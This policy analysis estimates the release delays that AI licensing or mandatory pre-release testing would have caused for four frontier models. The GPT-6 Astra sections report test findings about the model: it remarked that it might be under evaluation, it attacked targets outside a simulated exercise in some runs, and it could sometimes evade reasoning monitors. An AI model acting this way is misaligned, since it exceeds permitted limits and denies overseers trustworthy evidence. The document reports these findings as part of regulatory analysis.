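| Stage | CFPB | Oversight body (assumed) | Models released since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens | July 2011 | End of December 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 |
| Gets a director | January 2012 | Mid-June 2025 | Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 |
| Issues its main rule | January 2013 | Late June 2026 | Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5 |
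| The rule takes effect | January 2014 | Late June 2027 | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra |

On this calendar, Grok 4 would have been the first of these models to come out while the body had a director, and no licensing rule would have been in force when any of them came out. The body could have moved faster than the CFPB, because it would have overseen a few dozen companies rather than thousands of lenders, and Congress could have written the license conditions into the statute rather than leaving them to a rule. But the CFPB took over powers and staff from existing agencies, and it got its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from annual budget votes. An AI regulator would have had to hire nearly all its experts from the companies it was going to license, or compete with those companies for them.

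The calendar also assumes that developers could keep releasing models until the rules were ready, as lenders could keep issuing mortgages. If the statute had banned unlicensed releases from its first day, OpenAI could not have released GPT-4o in May 2024. It would have had to wait more than seven months for the oversight body to open, and longer for a decision. Congress probably would not have intended this delay, but a carelessly chosen effective date could have caused it. The same mistake in the 2025 bill would have delayed releases by at most 90 days if the department met its deadline.

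The four cases below ignore these timelines and assume that the law was already in force and the testers already at work, so the delays come from the review itself.

### GPT-4

The framework names GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, almost six months before the senators published the framework. Congress would have had to pass a law much earlier to require a license for that release.

OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Some outsiders were using the model well before its official launch, through a preview of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot that opened on 7 February 2023. Microsoft later disclosed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. The February date would matter under the 2025 bill's definition of deployment.

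If testers had received the model on 31 August 2022 (an assumed day, since OpenAI gave only the month), they would have had 160 days before the Bing preview. Neither a 30-day test nor a 150-day test would have caused a delay, unless the authority had insisted on testing the final version.

The 2025 bill would not have covered GPT-4, because the model's estimated compute is below the bill's threshold, so OpenAI could have sold it without sending the Department of Energy anything.

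A license for training would have required a judgment in 2022 or earlier, before anyone had seen what GPT-4 could do. Examiners would have had some evidence, since OpenAI reported predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. But such forecasts worked better for average scores than for particular abilities, and a regulator worried about weapons would have cared mostly about those abilities.

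### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, less than three months before Hawley introduced the 2025 bill. The bill would probably have covered the model, whose estimated compute is well above the threshold.

xAI has not published the date on which it finished the model or any date on which a government office got access. It did not sign a testing agreement with CAISI until May 2026. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed at the same time, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had agreements. CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but it had no such arrangement with xAI when Grok 4 came out.

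If xAI could have given access to the finished Grok 4 10 days before launch, a compulsory 30-day test would have delayed the release by 20 days. The 10-day figure is a guess, but xAI appears to have left itself little time for preparation. It published Grok 4's model card, the document describing the model's tests and safeguards, on 20 August, six weeks after the release. If xAI had been ready to give access 30 days before launch, there would have been no delay.

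The framework could also have affected the model card, because it would require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. If a statute had made this information due at release, xAI would have had to prepare it six weeks sooner. This would not necessarily have delayed the release by six weeks, because the company could have written the card while still training the model.

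An authority with the power to refuse would have had an obvious reason to look closely at Grok 4. On 8 July, the day before the launch, the version of Grok then running on the social network X praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed a faulty update to the chatbot's instructions rather than the underlying model. A regulator who accepted this could have asked for better checks on such updates, which might take a few days, while one who doubted it could have demanded new tests of Grok 4, which would have added to the delay for as long as they ran.

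### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to a few dozen organizations that maintain important software, so they could find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers had similar tools.

The 2025 bill counts access for selected partners as deployment, so if the model exceeded the compute threshold, the ban would have applied on 7 April, even though there was no public launch.

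Anthropic's employees had used an early version since 24 February, 42 days before partners got access on 7 April. If government testers had also received it on 24 February, a 30-day test would have ended on 26 March and delayed nobody. If they had insisted on testing the version meant for partners, and assuming they received it only a week before 7 April, the partners would have waited another 23 days.

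A 23-day delay could reduce security as well as improve it. The partners would have started repairing their software that much later, since the bill makes no exception for defensive work. Attackers would not have had Mythos Preview during those days either, so the harm from the delay depends on how soon they could have got something comparable. The case for an exception is strongest when a rival model with similar abilities is only weeks away.

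A power to refuse could be more selective than the bill's all-or-nothing ban. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that when the government partly lifted its restrictions on the later Mythos 5 in June, it allowed roughly 100 companies and federal agencies to use the model. An authority could similarly have approved Mythos Preview for the partners and refused a general launch. That refusal would have caused no delay, because Anthropic was not planning one.

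### GPT-6 Astra

Astra has the best-documented release timeline of the four. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published 249 pages of results in which the model solved ten open mathematics problems, according to Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release*. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had a "critical" level of hacking ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected safety organizations would test the model. The first customers got access on 3 September.

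If the government received the model on 7 August (an assumed date), it had 27 days before the release. A compulsory 30-day test would have ended on 6 September and delayed the release by three days. If the government had received access on 1 August, when the model was already producing publishable mathematics, the test would have caused no delay.

The public might not have noticed a three-day delay. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra went first to a limited set of organizations and that ChatGPT subscribers were to get it "in the coming days". Those organizations would have received the model three days later, but subscribers might still have received it on schedule.

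The real review seems to have been shorter than 30 days. Altman spoke of it on 2 September as already done, so if it began no earlier than 7 August, it took at most 26 days. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, citing Axios, reports that Altman also said working with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would matter more as models became more capable.

These figures do not include OpenAI's own earlier delay. A White House official told Axios on 7 August that the company had informed the administration of "plans to delay the release". The original release date is not public. If it was 20 August, OpenAI's own safety work delayed the model by 14 days, and a compulsory test ending on 6 September would have brought the total to 17. The law would have caused only the last three days of delay, because the test would have run alongside work OpenAI was already doing.

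#### Which version to test

OpenAI kept changing Astra's safeguards during August. On 1 September it judged them sufficient for release, although it was still testing them with a new round of attacks. If an authority had refused to begin its 30-day test until that day, Astra would have come out on 1 October, 28 days later than it did. Testing an earlier version would have cut the delay by 25 days, but the results might not have applied to the final safeguards.

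The private testers worked much faster. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). During the tests, Astra's reasoning often included remarks that it might be in an evaluation. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it observed were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Requiring a three-day test like this would not have delayed any releases, but it would have given a regulator little reliable evidence.

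Some dangerous abilities can be detected quickly. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used web browser without giving it any hints. After 29 hours, it produced a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and it adapted the attack to the official version in another 12. A competent government team could have confirmed Astra's hacking ability within a week. It takes longer to determine how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

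The UK AI Security Institute studied that second problem by giving Astra difficult hacking exercises in simulations where internet access seemed to have been left available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into public software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI released the model, partly to learn whether Astra behaved this way because it recognized the simulation. It published an article on the findings on 28 September, and waiting for that article would have delayed the release by 25 days.

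#### What a refusal could have rested on

An authority with the power to refuse Astra could have done so on several grounds, and the length of the delay would have depended on which it chose.

An objection to the attacks in AISI's simulations might have been easy to satisfy, because clearer instructions almost eliminated the attacks. OpenAI could have added such instructions to its products within days, but customers who connect the model to their own software would not always use them.

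A refusal based on monitoring would have been much harder to resolve. Developers can watch for misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about misbehavior than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. The company was still investigating the causes at release, so if an authority had demanded a repair first, nobody could have estimated how long it would take. OpenAI released the model because its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules, and a regulator could reasonably have accepted the same argument.

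### The results

The next table puts the four cases on the same footing. It relies on these assumed numbers:

- Testing takes 30 days, the longest access period under the 2026 executive order.
- After one refusal, repairs and retesting take 18 days, the length of the government's restrictions on Fable 5.
- Testers get GPT-4 on 31 August 2022, Grok 4 10 days before release, Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and Astra on 7 August 2026.
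- If a license also covers training, the developer submits its final plan 30 days before the run and the authority needs 30 days to review it.

Mythos Preview and Astra are also assumed to exceed the bill's compute threshold, because neither developer has published a compute figure. In each pair, the first number is the release delay in days and the second is the training delay.

| Model | Days from access to first outside use | 2025 bill as written | Testing must finish first | Authority refuses once |
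|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 160 (assumed) | 0 / 0 (not covered) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 or 18 |
| Grok 4 | 10 (assumed) | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 38 / 0 or 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42 (assumed) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 or 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 (assumed) | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 21 / 0 or 18 |

The column for the bill as written uses the narrower reading of "participate" and assumes that developers answer the department's requests on time. The framework as written has no column because its text does not specify a review or a date from which to count a delay. If the framework licensed companies, a developer that already held a license would face no release delay. If Congress had required a permit for each model, the second column of results would apply when the authority approved the model at the first attempt, and the third when it refused once.

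The training delay is zero wherever the check comes at release, because each developer had finished its main training run by then. The 18-day delay applies only if the authority can also stop a run from starting, and does so once. None of the four developers has published the planned start of its run, so the table applies the same assumption to all of them. Starting a run 18 days late would probably delay the release too, but the table leaves out that further delay. It also leaves out OpenAI's own training pauses in August, because no law caused them.

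### Which assumption matters most

The length of testing moves the results more than any other assumed number. With the access dates held fixed, the release delay when testing must finish first would be:

| Days of testing | Grok 4 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (as for GPT-5.6) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| 60 | 50 | 18 | 33 |
| 90 | 80 | 48 | 63 |

For these three models, the average delay rises from less than a day with 11 days of testing to 64 days with 90. The access date matters less than the length of the test, which neither proposal limits. Even a developer that hands over its model on the planned release date is delayed only by the length of the test, so with 30 days of testing, the choice of access date can change the delay by at most 30 days.

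Repair time after a refusal has no limit either, but it affects only refused models. If an authority refused one model in ten and each repair took 18 days, the average delay per model would rise by at most 1.8 days, whereas a month of extra testing would apply to every model.

Part of the testing time depends on how rare a fault the testers hope to find. If a model misbehaves in a fraction q of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once is

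n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

Testers need 24 runs to detect behavior as common as Astra's 60 attacks in 499 runs, but about 750 to detect behavior that occurs in 2 of 500. If each run took 29 hours, as Astra's first browser attack did, and the laboratory could handle 50 runs at once (an assumed number), 750 runs would take 18 days. If it could handle only ten at once, they would take 91 days. A shortage of computers could therefore add months to a test that would otherwise delay nobody.

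A backlog would delay releases just as a longer test would. If the 2025 bill had become law in September 2025 and the program had opened on 28 December with one team, that team would have faced five models already on sale that may exceed the threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. At 30 days each, they would have occupied the team until 27 May 2026. If the team tested models strictly in order, it would have finished with Mythos Preview on 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic actually gave the model to its partners. The results table shows no delay for the same model.

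Five teams would have cleared the backlog by 27 January. With only one team, officials could have put new models first. The team would then have started on Mythos Preview on 26 February and finished on 28 March, ten days before Anthropic needed the result. The three older models still in line would each have waited another 30 days.
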